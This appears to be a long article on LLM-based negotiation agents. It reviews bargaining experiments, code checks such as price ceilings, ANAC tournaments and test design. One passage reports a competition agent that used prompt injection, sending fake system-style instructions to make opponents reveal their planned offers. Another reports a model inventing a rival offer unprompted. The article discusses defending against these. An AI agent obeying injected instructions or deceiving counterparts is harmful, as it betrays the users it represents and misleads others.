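Here u is the utility of the outcome, r the agent's reservation value and m its best possible utility. The second part divides one extra point between the two agents. τ measures how well the agent has estimated its opponent's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ′ measures how well the opponent has estimated the agent's. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, the agent gets two-thirds of the point. The league finished in August 2026, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). Its total scores cannot show whether deception leads to better deals, because an agent that misleads its opponent gets more of the extra point even if the outcome is no better.

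The league's agents mislead each other through the offers they choose. An agent buying a laptop could do the same by asking for fast delivery that the buyer barely cares about, then giving it up in return for a lower price. This is closer to opening at $700 than to inventing a quotation, since the agent makes no false statement about the world. But some buyers would object, so the mandate should specify whether the agent may do it.

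One can reasonably argue for letting a buyer's agent lie about alternatives. Human hagglers often bluff, and the firm's agent may claim to have another customer waiting. A buyer whose agent never bluffs gives up a tactic that the other side may be using against her.

For a consumer, though, the case against inventing quotations is stronger. The firm may cancel the contract. And if a company's agents often invent quotations, firms will stop believing them, and its customers with real quotations will lose the benefit. A genuine quotation is often easy to get, holds up if the firm checks it, and tells the buyer where to go if the firm refuses to match it.

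If the firm asks for the most the buyer would pay, the agent can decline to answer without being dishonest. It should decline every time, even when her limit is low and revealing it might help her. If it answered only when her limit was low, the firm could take a refusal to mean that her limit was high.

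## Building the agent on a language model

Most consumers will want an agent that takes instructions in plain English, and many firms' agents will bargain in plain English too. A language model handles the conversation well, but the developer has to decide what else it should do. In one design, the model takes the buyer's instructions, reads the firm's messages, chooses each offer and decides when to accept. In the other, ordinary code chooses the offers and applies the acceptance rule, and the model only translates between the code's numbers and English.

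For the laptop, the first design needs little more than a prompt with the $900 limit and the ten rounds. It can handle a proposal nobody planned for, such as a newer model with a scratched lid. The second design needs someone to define the issues and choose a concession schedule, and it would have to ask the buyer about the scratch. But it can't offer $910 by mistake, because the code never produces a price above the limit.

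### Letting code set the price

Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, tested the second design when language models were much weaker than they are now. They had models bargain over 930 products from Amazon's price history, with ChatGPT on the other side. Each buyer could spend up to 80% of the list price, and the seller's cost was the lowest price on record. When the models made their own decisions, almost all of them lost money overall as buyers, because they often paid more than their budgets. They also opened too high. GPT-4's first bid averaged 90% of its budget. With a $900 limit on the laptop, that would mean opening at $810, which is $50 above the firm's cost.

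The researchers then took the decisions away from the model. In turn t of at most T turns, an offer generator calculated

offer(t) = (0.5 + 0.5 · t/T) · budget

If the seller's price was no higher than the offer the code had generated, the code accepted it. Otherwise, the code made its offer and the model, as "narrator", wrote a message to go with it. All seven models tested with this offer generator did far better than without it. With Yi-34B, the buyer made a deal in 90% of the sessions where one was possible, up from 34%. Phi-2, a small model with no training in conversation, completed 890 of the 930 sessions in the required format, up from 47.

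Much of the gain came from bargaining against a weak seller, ChatGPT. With Mixtral as narrator, the buyer's average profit was 1.24 times the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, so ChatGPT was often selling at a loss. For the laptop, the same result would mean a price of $726, below the seller's $760 cost, and a firm with its own price floor would refuse it. Against such a firm, the formula's offers would start at $450 and not pass $760 until turn seven, when the firm might already have left. A simple formula can prevent a weak model's worst mistakes, but these figures greatly overstate what it would save against a competent seller.

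Later systems divide the work similarly. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The agent draws each counter-offer at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price, and a language model writes the message.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) compares the two designs. Freight brokers buy transport from carriers, much as a consumer's agent buys a laptop. One broker calculated its offers with a concession formula, and the other used GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, to make every decision. Both negotiated with the same five scripted carriers for up to ten rounds, and the brokers' target price changed during the talks.

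| | Formula | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average saving on those deals, as a share of the price range | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| Average saving over all talks (the two rows above multiplied) | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Times the broker lowered its own offer, per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

If a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero, the two brokers did equally well. The model did better with stubborn carriers, reaching a deal with the toughest type 33% of the time, compared with 4% for the formula. This may be partly because the formula stopped at its target, around the middle of the permitted range, while the model could go to the top. A stronger model might have beaten the formula.

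The clearest difference was that the model repeatedly offered less than it had before, which a carrier may take as bad faith. Its prompt did not forbid this, but a formula can rule it out even when the limit changes. In the earlier example, the laptop agent had just offered $820 in round six when another shop quoted $840. A straight schedule from $700 to the new limit would lower its offer to $798 in round seven. The method of Nguyen and colleagues instead continues from the first point on the new schedule that is no lower than the last offer, so the agent offers $826 and then $840.

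Developers can also train the model to make better decisions. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this with buyer agents, as Liu and colleagues did with a seller agent. Training works well alongside code because a program can check a trained model's offers as easily as an untrained one's.

### What went wrong when models decided everything

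Zhu and colleagues gave the models full control. They tested nine: o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, two DeepSeek models, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They collected list prices for 100 real products, had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs, and sampled 50 of the products for the main experiment. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of at most 30 rounds. The buyer's prompt included its budget, which the researchers set at five levels. The last column shows each level for the laptop.

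| Budget | For the laptop |
|---|---|
| 120% of the list price | $1,200 |
| List price | $1,000 |
| Halfway between list price and cost | $880 |
| Cost | $760 |
| 80% of cost | $608 |

At the lowest level, both sides should refuse to trade. The prompt told the buyer to get the lowest price it could, to reject anything over budget, and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak model costs its user by comparing 39 cases in which all the model pairings they examined had reached a deal. Compared with deals where DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, buyers with a weaker model paid 1.1 to 2.1% more, and sellers with a weaker model received 6.9 to 14.1% less. On an $850 laptop, the buyer would lose $9 to $18 and the seller would lose $59 to $120, while the seller's whole profit at that price is $90. However, the average payment in these cases was about $1.4 million,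 so the percentages mostly reflect how the models bargained over houses.

Some buyer agents also went over budget, from 0.4% of cases with GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. Even o3, which was among the best bargainers, overspent in 2.7% of cases. The problem was worst when budgets were small, and no model overspent when its budget was at or above the list price.

Some buyers with plenty of money paid more than the list price, often after the seller had asked about their budget early on. Many buyers answered, and the seller then based its price on the answer. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never paid above list price, but the other four models did.

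Larger budgets also led to smaller discounts. The difference between the best and worst budget levels was almost 9 percentage points, or nearly $90 on the laptop. Part of this difference may arise because a buyer who can't afford the list price must get a discount or go without. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with large budgets accept a price as soon as it was affordable. The prompt gave them a budget but no reservation price, so they could judge an offer only against the budget. A laptop buyer would have the same problem if her agent were told about the $1,500 in her bank account but not about the other shop.

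Finally, some negotiations never reached a decision. A buyer with too little money would keep asking for a discount after the seller had given its final price, until the 30 rounds ran out. Qwen2.5-7B did this most often.

### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

Newer models have replaced all nine of these. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations using nine other models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Those three were their makers' flagships at the time but are no longer the latest. A retailer and a supplier bargained over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the retailer knew whether demand was likely to be high or low. Both sides had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money.

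In the main experiment, where each model bargained with itself, the three older or smaller "baseline" models agreed to a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and the flagships never did. In another 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different companies, three ended in such a contract, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overspending rate in the earlier study but the highest failure rate here, at 36.2%, probably because the task was harder. A shopper with a fixed budget only has to compare two numbers, while the retailer had to work out its expected revenue from uncertain demand to tell whether a contract was profitable. A consumer's agent faces a similar but easier problem when its limit depends on the package. Developers should have code calculate those limits, even if the model can reliably compare $910 with $900.

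These results are encouraging about loss-making deals, but they don't show whether agents would keep a budget secret, because Liang and Xu did not give their agents budgets to protect. Another recent paper, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* by Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, reports that models still struggle to bargain strategically and adapt to people, and proposes feedback based on the utility of each outcome.

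### How models concede compared with people and theory

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people with four small OpenAI models in the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer would pay at most $235,000, and the seller would take no less than $225,000. Each model played both sides 100 times. To describe the pace of concessions, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

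offer(x) = d + b · tanh(a · x − c)

Here x is the turn, and a determines how abruptly the offers change. With T turns in total, they measured rigidity as

1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T)

A value near 1 means that a side made most of its concessions in a short burst, and a value near 0 means that it conceded steadily. Human buyers scored 0.64, so their period of rapid concessions took up about a third of the talks. The model buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39. Steady concessions make a buyer's limit easier to estimate.

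People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept, and with several of the models the seller often revealed its limit early. Shah and colleagues then varied each side's deadline and its alternatives to a deal. With details of the house in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1-nano's was always between $233,800 and $235,000. The price depended heavily on the model and hardly at all on the strength of the buyer's position. They conclude that better models do not bargain better, but four small models from one company are too few to support that.

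Models' bargaining can also be compared with economic theory. Deng (2024) found in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* that models with very little prompting bargained broadly as theory predicts. Liang and Xu measured the difference more exactly by calculating the equilibrium of their game. The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain, but took almost three rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 that theory predicted. The extra rounds would not matter to a laptop buyer who loses nothing by waiting.

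The models also divided the gain more evenly than theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the gain, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When delay hurt the seller more, the buyer got 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. If the same shares applied to the $140 at stake in the laptop sale, a buyer in a weak position would get about $38 more than in equilibrium, and one in a strong position would get about $28 less. Both these models and the house-sale models responded too little to bargaining power, although the house-sale models went to extremes while these went towards the middle.

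The result also depends on which model is on the other side. When each model bargained with itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen. Qwen's figure is high partly because its models are weak sellers. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' flagship models. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got more as either buyer or seller. A company choosing a model for its shoppers should therefore test it as a buyer against the models that sellers will probably use. Paying for more reasoning may not get shoppers a better deal. When GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer, it reached agreement sooner, but the buyer's share did not change significantly.

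In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several frontier language models and specially built statistical agents played the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, although these were often rejected. People and language models earned about the same in total, but the models were more conservative.

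Telling a language model to be tough may not be enough to change this. Nguyen and colleagues gave a model the role of a carrier that hardly concedes and walks away early. It reached a deal with the formula-based broker in 53% of negotiations, compared with 4% for a scripted program in the same role. The two versions followed slightly different rules, but the gap is large. A developer who wants an agent to hold at $830 should put that price in the code.

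### Friendly and forceful agents

Instructions about an agent's manner make a difference. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote prompts for negotiation agents. The agents took part in more than 180,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came mainly from their prompts. The researchers used another model to score how much each prompt emphasised dominance and warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side.

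Warm agents reached more deals in every kind of negotiation. In negotiations over several issues they also earned more overall, but only because fewer of their talks ended without a deal. They got less from the deals they made than colder agents did, while dominant agents got more. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent told to win by ruthless tactics, which did badly because the others kept walking away. Another agent, told to act as a therapist and then use what it learned to get all it could, did well both at reaching deals and at getting value from them.

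People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways, so warmth may not fully explain the better results. The competition's ranking also rewarded agents for leaving the other side satisfied, which matters little to someone buying one laptop. For her, a friendly tone is worth having if it keeps the firm negotiating. When code sets the price, the narrator can write warmly without changing her $830 offer.

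The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by analysing its aims, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away. Its prompt also told it to hide this reasoning from the other side. Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which means putting instructions for a model into text that the model reads. It sent messages that looked like system instructions and got opponents to reveal the offers they planned to make. It was among the best at winning value for itself, though its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 12%. The mandate's disclosure rules have to withstand this kind of attack, and telling a model to keep secrets is a weak defence if it also obeys instructions in its opponent's messages.

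### Checks to build around the model

A safer agent can use one model to read the firm's messages and another to write the replies, with code making the decisions in between:

```
for each message from the firm:
    fields = reader model extracts the action, total price,
             warranty, delivery and any other terms

    if a field is missing or a term is new:
        ask the firm or the buyer; wait for the answer

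    decision = accept, counter-offer or leave    # ordinary code

    if decision is accept:
        check the total against the limit for this package
        ask the firm to confirm the exact terms
        buy only if the confirmed terms match
    otherwise:
        writer model puts the decision into words
        check that the message contains the right price
        send it
```

Each check answers a failure described above, but researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

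| Check | What it prevents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Price ceiling in code | Deals above the buyer's limit | Xia and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues tested it as part of a complete agent |
| Budget kept out of the prompt | Revealing the budget, paying above list price, settling early | No direct test; Zhu and colleagues always put the budget in the prompt |
| Offers read into fields and confirmed | Misread prices, and remarks taken for offers | Several experiments use it, without measuring how many errors it prevents |
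| Round limit | Endless haggling | Almost every experiment has one, but none of these compares results with and without it |
| Firm's messages treated as data | Hidden instructions | Vaccaro and colleagues showed that the attack works; the defence is untested here |

The price ceiling is worth having even with a strong model. Three contracts in 1,440 negotiations lost money, and at that rate a company buying for a million shoppers would make about 2,000 bad purchases. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, though they did not test them. The ceiling works only if the model has no way to accept a deal or pay that bypasses it.

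When code makes the decisions, it is easy to keep the budget out of the prompt. The prompt for the next message has to include the $780 offer, but not the $900 limit or the $1,500 in the bank. The model then can't disclose those figures if the firm asks what the buyer can afford. A large budget also can't lead the model to settle early, because the code decides what to accept.

It can be hard to tell which prices in a message are offers. Suppose the firm's agent writes that it could do $845 with slow delivery and that most customers add the $40 protection plan. The message contains two prices, and the $845 may or may not be an offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by having agents submit formal offers through a separate tool and use messages only for talk. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with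 Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer accepts by copying the seller's last offer exactly. The simulated supplier in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) makes its decisions in code, and the system refuses an acceptance unless the price is within half a cent of the supplier's current quote.

Before it pays, the agent should restate the total and the terms and wait for the firm to confirm them, which catches the errors that remain. Liang and Xu had two different models extract the terms of 276 deals, and the models disagreed about the payment in only one. That contract gave a price per unit instead of the total, and a wider search found four contracts with this mistake. An agent buying a laptop could similarly confuse the price before shipping with the full cost.

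The writer model needs checking as well. Zhang and colleagues used a model to speak for their simulated opponents, and told it to repeat the exact price, leave the decision unchanged and add no new information. The last instruction matters because models sometimes bluff without being asked. In the house sale, o4-mini invented an alternative in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. Code can easily check the price in a message but can't easily detect a made-up rival offer, so a template is safer for any message about other shops.

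A round limit stops a deadlock, but the code should still apply the last-turn acceptance rule before it ends the talks.

Treating the firm's messages as data means that nothing in them can change the agent's instructions. A model can be prompted to follow this rule, but the agent's structure can do more to enforce it. The reader model receives the firm's text but no secrets, and it can only fill in fields. If a hidden instruction makes it report $600 when the price is $860, the confirmation step exposes the difference before the buyer pays. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a formula that never reads the carrier's messages is safe from such attacks, which is true if the formula depends only on time. If it also reacts to the firm's concessions, a false price in the fields could still lead the agent to make a worse offer.

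The agents could also bargain without free text. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers and formal replies, the rate of agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible gain fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. If a firm's system accepts structured offers, the laptop agent could bargain that way and use its language model only to ask about the battery.

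## Testing agents in tournaments

A developer can't tell from an agent's code how much it will save a buyer, because the price also depends on the seller's agent. Developers usually test an agent by running it against many others. ANAC, the yearly competition for negotiating agents, has done this since 2010, and much of the evidence above on concessions and acceptance rules comes from its agents and scenarios.

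### How a tournament works

An ANAC scenario consists of a set of possible deals and two private utility functions, one for each side. In the standard format, every agent meets every other agent in every scenario. Each pair plays each scenario twice, swapping sides the second time, because one side may be easier to satisfy. ANAC then ranks the agents by their average utility.

Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, describe the 2011 competition, for which 18 teams each submitted an agent and a scenario. The number of sessions in the qualifying round was

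(18 × 17 / 2) pairs × 2 sides × 18 scenarios = 5,508

The organisers ran each one three times, with a limit of three minutes per session. The designers of the best eight agents then spent two weeks improving them before a final with eight scenarios. Every session started with a fresh copy of each agent, so agents could not carry over information about opponents from earlier sessions.

The sessions ran on GENIUS, a program that stores agents and scenarios, runs tournaments and analyses the results. Recent competitions use NegMAS, a similar platform for agents written in Python. ANAC publishes the entrants' code, so researchers can test new agents against past winners.

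### How the tasks changed

In the first competition, in 2010, deals kept their full value until the deadline. In 2011 the organisers made some deals lose value over time. In that year's laptop scenario, a deal at the deadline was worth 42% of the same deal at the start. In 2012 each agent had a private reservation value, according to *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations*.

The scenarios also grew. Those of 2014 had between 10 and 50 issues, and an agent could no longer value a deal by adding up a separate score for each issue. Buron and colleagues point out that even the smallest scenario had ten billion possible deals. Later competitions moved to negotiations among more than two parties and to particular applications. In 2019 the agents had to work from a partial ranking of deals instead of their user's utility function.

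In a separate supply-chain league, each agent runs a factory. It bargains with several suppliers and customers at once to buy materials and sell products, and pays a penalty if it can't deliver what it promised. In the 2022 main league, each session had 50 rounds. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a 2022 entrant and explains that ANAC measured both an agent's own utility and social welfare, the sum of the two sides' utilities. In the 2024 league, the main unknown was the opponent's reservation value.

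In the main league in 2025, one agent, the centre, bargained with several others in turn, and its score depended on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter negotiated salary and office days with several employers and counted only the best offer, as a laptop buyer would with several shops. In another, a buyer wanted a fixed total quantity from several sellers and lost utility for buying more or less. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of negotiations, and many agents struggled to fit them in memory.

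*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that RUFL and SAC Agent shared first place among 17 entrants. Each scored 0.399, the average of its results as the centre and as one of the other agents. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals to a limited depth. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning to set its pace of concessions and bargained as if no later deals would follow. UFunAtAgent, which came third with 0.382, also ignored later deals. An agent could therefore place near the top without looking ahead, although Aydoğan and colleagues think that ignoring later deals holds an agent back.

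Since 2020, every finalist in the supply-chain league had been able to beat the previous year's winner. That changed in 2025 in the simpler of the league's two tracks. The 2024 winner ran again and scored 1.0915, slightly more than the three new agents that shared the prize, which scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896.

ANAC also ran a pilot in 2025 in which people at a conference held 1,456 negotiations against agents, over trade, survival tools and groceries. A full league followed, which gave prizes for agents' own results and for subjective evaluation, according to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026). The main league of 2026 rewarded agents for misleading each other. ChangAgent led ANAC's online leaderboard for the season with 5,154 points, and AgentNexus_2.0 was second with 5,092, after 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. The leaderboard is separate from the final ranking. For 2027,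 ANAC plans a league in which an agent and a person bargain as a team against a third party.

### Did the best agent win in 2011?

The two strongest agents in 2011 bargained differently. HardHeaded followed a preset concession schedule and used a frequency model to choose among offers that were equally good for itself. Gahboninho used its first few offers to test whether the opponent was adapting to it. It gave up almost nothing if the opponent adapted, but became more flexible if the opponent stayed tough, to avoid ending without a deal.

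Gahboninho won the qualifying round with an average utility of 0.756, ahead of HardHeaded's 0.708. In the final, HardHeaded scored higher, with 0.749 to Gahboninho's 0.740. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that Gahboninho did better in the qualifying round because the weaker agents, which were then eliminated, were easier for it to exploit. The scenarios also changed between rounds, and the designers may have altered their agents.

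HardHeaded had the best score in only three of the eight final scenarios. In six of the eight, the worst agent scored at least 80% as much as the best, so those scenarios barely affected the ranking. The other two, Energy and Nice or Die, had the most strongly opposed preferences. Nice or Die had only three outcomes: a deal worth 0.3 to each side, and two lopsided deals worth 1 to one side and 0.16 to the other. ValueModelAgent never accepted anything worth less than 0.7, so it could not accept the even split. It averaged 0.137 in Nice or Die and 0.037 in Energy, and came last overall. Without those two scenarios, it would have come second, with 0.793 to HardHeaded's 0.797.

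To explain the results, Baarslag and colleagues measured how far each agent gave way to two simple opponents, one that conceded steadily and one that never moved. They defined

concession rate = (1 − m) / (1 − y)

where m is the lowest utility the agent demanded in its own offers, and y is what it would get from the deal its opponent likes best. For example, if $900 is the best price the firm can hope for, a laptop agent whose highest offer is $830 has a concession rate of 0.65.

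HardHeaded had a concession rate of only 0.04 against the steady conceder, compared with 0.42 for IAMhaggler2011, which came third in the final. Agents that conceded less scored higher against this opponent, and differences in concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. They accounted for only 20% against the opponent that never moved, where an agent had to concede to get a deal and its acceptance rule mattered more.

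A tournament has a fixed set of opponents, but a company can replace an agent that is doing badly. Baarslag and colleagues therefore worked out what would happen if each participant could switch to another finalist's strategy whenever the switch would raise its own score. This required extra sessions in which each agent bargained with a copy of itself. HardHeaded averaged 0.576 in these sessions, and Gahboninho averaged 0.713.

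With just two participants, they never stopped switching strategies. The best strategy against Nice Tit-for-Tat was AgentK2, which scored 0.793. The best against AgentK2 was Gahboninho, with 0.744, and the best against Gahboninho was Nice Tit-for-Tat, with 0.716. Every starting pair led into this cycle, which did not include HardHeaded.

Eight participants choosing among eight strategies can form 6,435 line-ups. When participants switched strategies to score higher, 37% of these line-ups ended with seven participants using Gahboninho and one using Nice Tit-for-Tat, at which point nobody could gain by switching again. The other 63% led to a repeating series of line-ups in which HardHeaded always scored highest. When only the top three strategies were available, 92% of line-ups ended with all eight participants using Gahboninho.

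HardHeaded won the tournament, but it would not stay ahead in every line-up, because it depends on opponents that eventually accept its demands. In the Energy scenario, two copies of it never reached a deal, and the only stable line-up was one HardHeaded and seven Gahboninhos. A second participant that copied HardHeaded would have been worse off. A company whose buying agent never gives way faces the same risk, because sellers can respond with agents that never give way either.

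### Which part of an agent matters most

Baarslag combined 11 bidding strategies, 6 opponent-model options (including no model) and 24 acceptance conditions into 1,584 agents to see which part of an agent affects its results most. The parts came from ANAC entrants and simple standard strategies.

Baarslag measured each part's contribution with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that the choice of that part accounts for:

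η² = Σ (average score with the agent's version of the part − overall average)² / Σ (agent's score − overall average)²

Both sums run over all the agents. Suppose a patient bidding strategy scores 0.80 with one acceptance rule and 0.76 with another, while a hasty one scores 0.64 and 0.60 with the same two rules. The overall average is 0.70, and the two strategies average 0.78 and 0.62. The bidding strategy then accounts for 94% of the variation in scores, and the acceptance rule accounts for the other 6%.

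In the actual experiment, the shares were as follows:

| Part | Share of variation | Average utility, worst and best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding strategy | 58.2% | 0.63 and 0.79 |
| Acceptance condition | 11.8% | 0.65 and 0.75 |
| Opponent model | 3.5% | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Effects of particular combinations | 26.4% | |

The worst bidding strategy was a simple conceder, and the best came from CUHK Agent, the winner of ANAC 2012. Optimal stopping was the best acceptance strategy. With no opponent model, the score was 0.69. The better models all scored about the same, so an agent with a reasonable model had little to gain from a more accurate one.

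Nearly half of the combined effect came from pairing a bidding strategy with an acceptance condition. A good acceptance condition can make up for poor offers by taking a good deal when the other side proposes one, and attractive offers can make up for a poor acceptance condition.

The shares also depended on the opponent. Against one that conceded almost nothing until the deadline, bidding accounted for 77% of the variation and acceptance for 5%. Against one that conceded very quickly, bidding accounted for 42% and acceptance for 45%. The slow opponent's offers hardly differ from one another, so it matters little which one the agent accepts, and the price depends mainly on the agent's own concessions. When the opponent concedes quickly, the agent can gain a lot by accepting at the right moment.

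Baarslag then sorted the versions of each part into strong, medium and weak groups. Agents with three strong parts averaged 0.790, and those with three weak parts averaged 0.608. Otherwise strong agents averaged 0.761 with a weak opponent model but only 0.669 with weak bidding. Baarslag's group used this approach to build The Fawkes, which won ANAC 2013 against 18 other agents.

The percentages apply only to the set of parts Baarslag tested. If he had left out the simple conceder, bidding would probably have accounted for a smaller percentage. The models also estimated only the opponent's preferences. Baarslag recommends more work on predicting what an opponent will offer and accept, which an agent bargaining only over price also needs to do.

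### Are the tournaments a good test?

De Jonge took the success of MiCRO, which has no opponent model, as a sign that the usual scenarios were too easy. The 2011 scenarios, which the teams designed, support that criticism, since most were fairly small and cooperative. In a scenario about buying a company, every possible deal gave both sides at least 0.5. The laptop scenario covered the brand, the hard disk and the monitor, but not the price. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) also calls ANAC's tasks simple compared with its own, and notes that most entrants, including winners, follow hand-written rules.

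The organisers keep making the tasks harder, as they did with the linked deals of 2025, but simple agents do well even on hard tasks. For the second year running, the winners of both supply-chain tracks relied on rules designed for that market instead of complex opponent models. One of them, AS0, based its minimum prices on expected production and storage costs. Aydoğan and colleagues think that caution helps when an agent is holding many talks at once in a volatile market.

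When a simple agent wins a tournament, the task may be too easy, or it may be too unpredictable for complicated models to help. To find out which, a researcher can give a more complex agent the opponent's true preferences, much as TERMS-Bench does, and see whether it then beats the simple one.

Another criticism is that the rankings depend on who enters. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that DoNA, the runner-up in 2014, lost to every other agent in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) lists UFunAtAgent as eleventh of the twelve finalists on qualifying scores, though it came third in the final. The organisers' default agent came second with 4,862 points in a practice run with five entrants in May 2026, but last with 1,245 on the season's closing leaderboard. Other settings may also have changed in between.

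These changes do not make the results random. The organisers reran the 2011 final 30 times on a larger computer, and HardHeaded won again, while the agents in fourth to seventh place scored too closely to rank. Old agents also provide a fixed point of comparison, and ANAC (2025) compared new entrants in its supply-chain league with the previous year's top two. But a ranking shows only how an agent does against the opponents it faced, and no ANAC field was designed to resemble the firms that sell laptops.

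The speed of the older tournaments is a more serious problem for a shopping agent. In three minutes, two agents could easily exchange tens of thousands of offers, and some sessions reached several million. An agent could send random offers above its aspiration level until it found one the other side liked. Baarslag and colleagues doubted that this was realistic and suggested a minimum delay between offers.

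Later leagues have dealt with part of this problem. The 50 rounds used in 2022 are much closer to a purchase, and the 2026 rules set a fixed number of rounds that both agents know. Even so, an agent that needs 50 offers to learn what its opponent wants will not have learned it by the end of a ten-round purchase. The ban on remembering earlier sessions makes the contest fair, but a real firm can study thousands of earlier buyers.

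### A test for a buyer's agent

A developer can keep the tournament format and choose more suitable opponents and scenarios. For the laptop, the buyer's limit stays at $900 and the firm's lowest price varies:

| Firm's lowest price | Zone of agreement | What a good agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| $760 | $140 | Buy well below $900 |
| $880 | $20 | Buy, though it can save little |
| $940 | None | Leave without a deal |

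The test needs the last row because an agent that always reaches a deal would look perfect in the other two. Some scenarios should also include the warranty and delivery, so the agent has a chance to find packages that suit both sides.

At each of these prices, the agent should bargain with a tough seller that holds out until the last rounds, a soft one that concedes early, and an adaptive one that matches the buyer's concessions. The 2011 analysis suggests adding a seller that has learned from records of the agent's earlier sessions. If the agent reads ordinary text, some sellers should ask about the buyer's budget or hide instructions in their messages.

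The developer also needs a simple baseline, such as an agent that raises its offer in equal steps and accepts any price within its limit that is at least as good as its next offer. MiCRO is another good choice. The baseline should face the same sellers as the developer's agent, with the same random settings, so that luck affects both agents equally.

```
for each scenario:
    for each seller type:
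        repeat 30 times with new random settings:
            for agent in (new agent, baseline):
                run a session with agent as buyer
                run a session with agent as seller
                record the deal, the round, every offer
                and any breach of a limit
```

When the agent sells, it gets the firm's limit, and the test opponents buy with the same range of styles. Swapping the roles shows whether a good result comes from the agent or from a scenario that favours buyers. But the developer should report the two roles separately, because if the company's customers only buy, strong results as a seller can't make up for overpaying.

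The developer should also reserve some scenarios and sellers for a final test. In 2011, ANAC replaced its scenarios between the qualifying round and the final so that finalists could not benefit from tuning their agents to scenarios they had already seen.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Average over all sessions, counting each failure at the reservation value | 0.3 for a deal at $840, 0 for no deal |
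| Agreement rate | Deals divided by sessions, with separate figures for scenarios with and without a zone of agreement | 27 deals in 30 sessions is 90% |
| Share of the surplus | (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − firm's limit) | (900 − 840) / (900 − 760) = 43% |
| Distance from Pareto-optimal deals | Distance to the nearest deal that neither side could improve without hurting the other | 0 for any price in the zone, if price is the only issue |
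| Limit breaches | Number of offers and deals beyond the agent's limit | Any offer or deal above $900 |

A deal at $840 gives the buyer $60 of the $140 surplus, or 43%. A developer can calculate this share in a test because she set the firm's limit herself, but she usually can't for a real purchase. The dollar amount also matters, because when the zone is only $20 wide, a price of $890 gives the buyer half of the surplus but saves the buyer only $10.

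The distance from Pareto-optimal deals becomes useful when a negotiation covers more than one issue. In the earlier example of a warranty that costs the firm $25 and is worth $60 to the buyer, a deal at $850 without the warranty creates a total gain of $140, and including it would raise the total to $175. The nearest Pareto-optimal deal includes the warranty at $892.50 and gives each side another $17.50, so the distance is √(17.50² + 17.50²), or about $25. This measure does not show who got the larger share, so an agent can pay $899 for the laptop in a price-only negotiation and still score perfectly.

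Developers may be tempted to report the average price of completed deals, since it is easy to understand. It can favour the wrong agent. Suppose two agents each meet ten soft, ten adaptive and ten tough sellers, all with a lowest price of $760:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft sellers | 10 deals at $800 | 10 deals at $810 |
| Adaptive sellers | 10 deals at $840 | 2 deals at $850 |
| Tough sellers | 10 deals at $880 | No deals |
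| Average price of completed deals | $840 | $817 |
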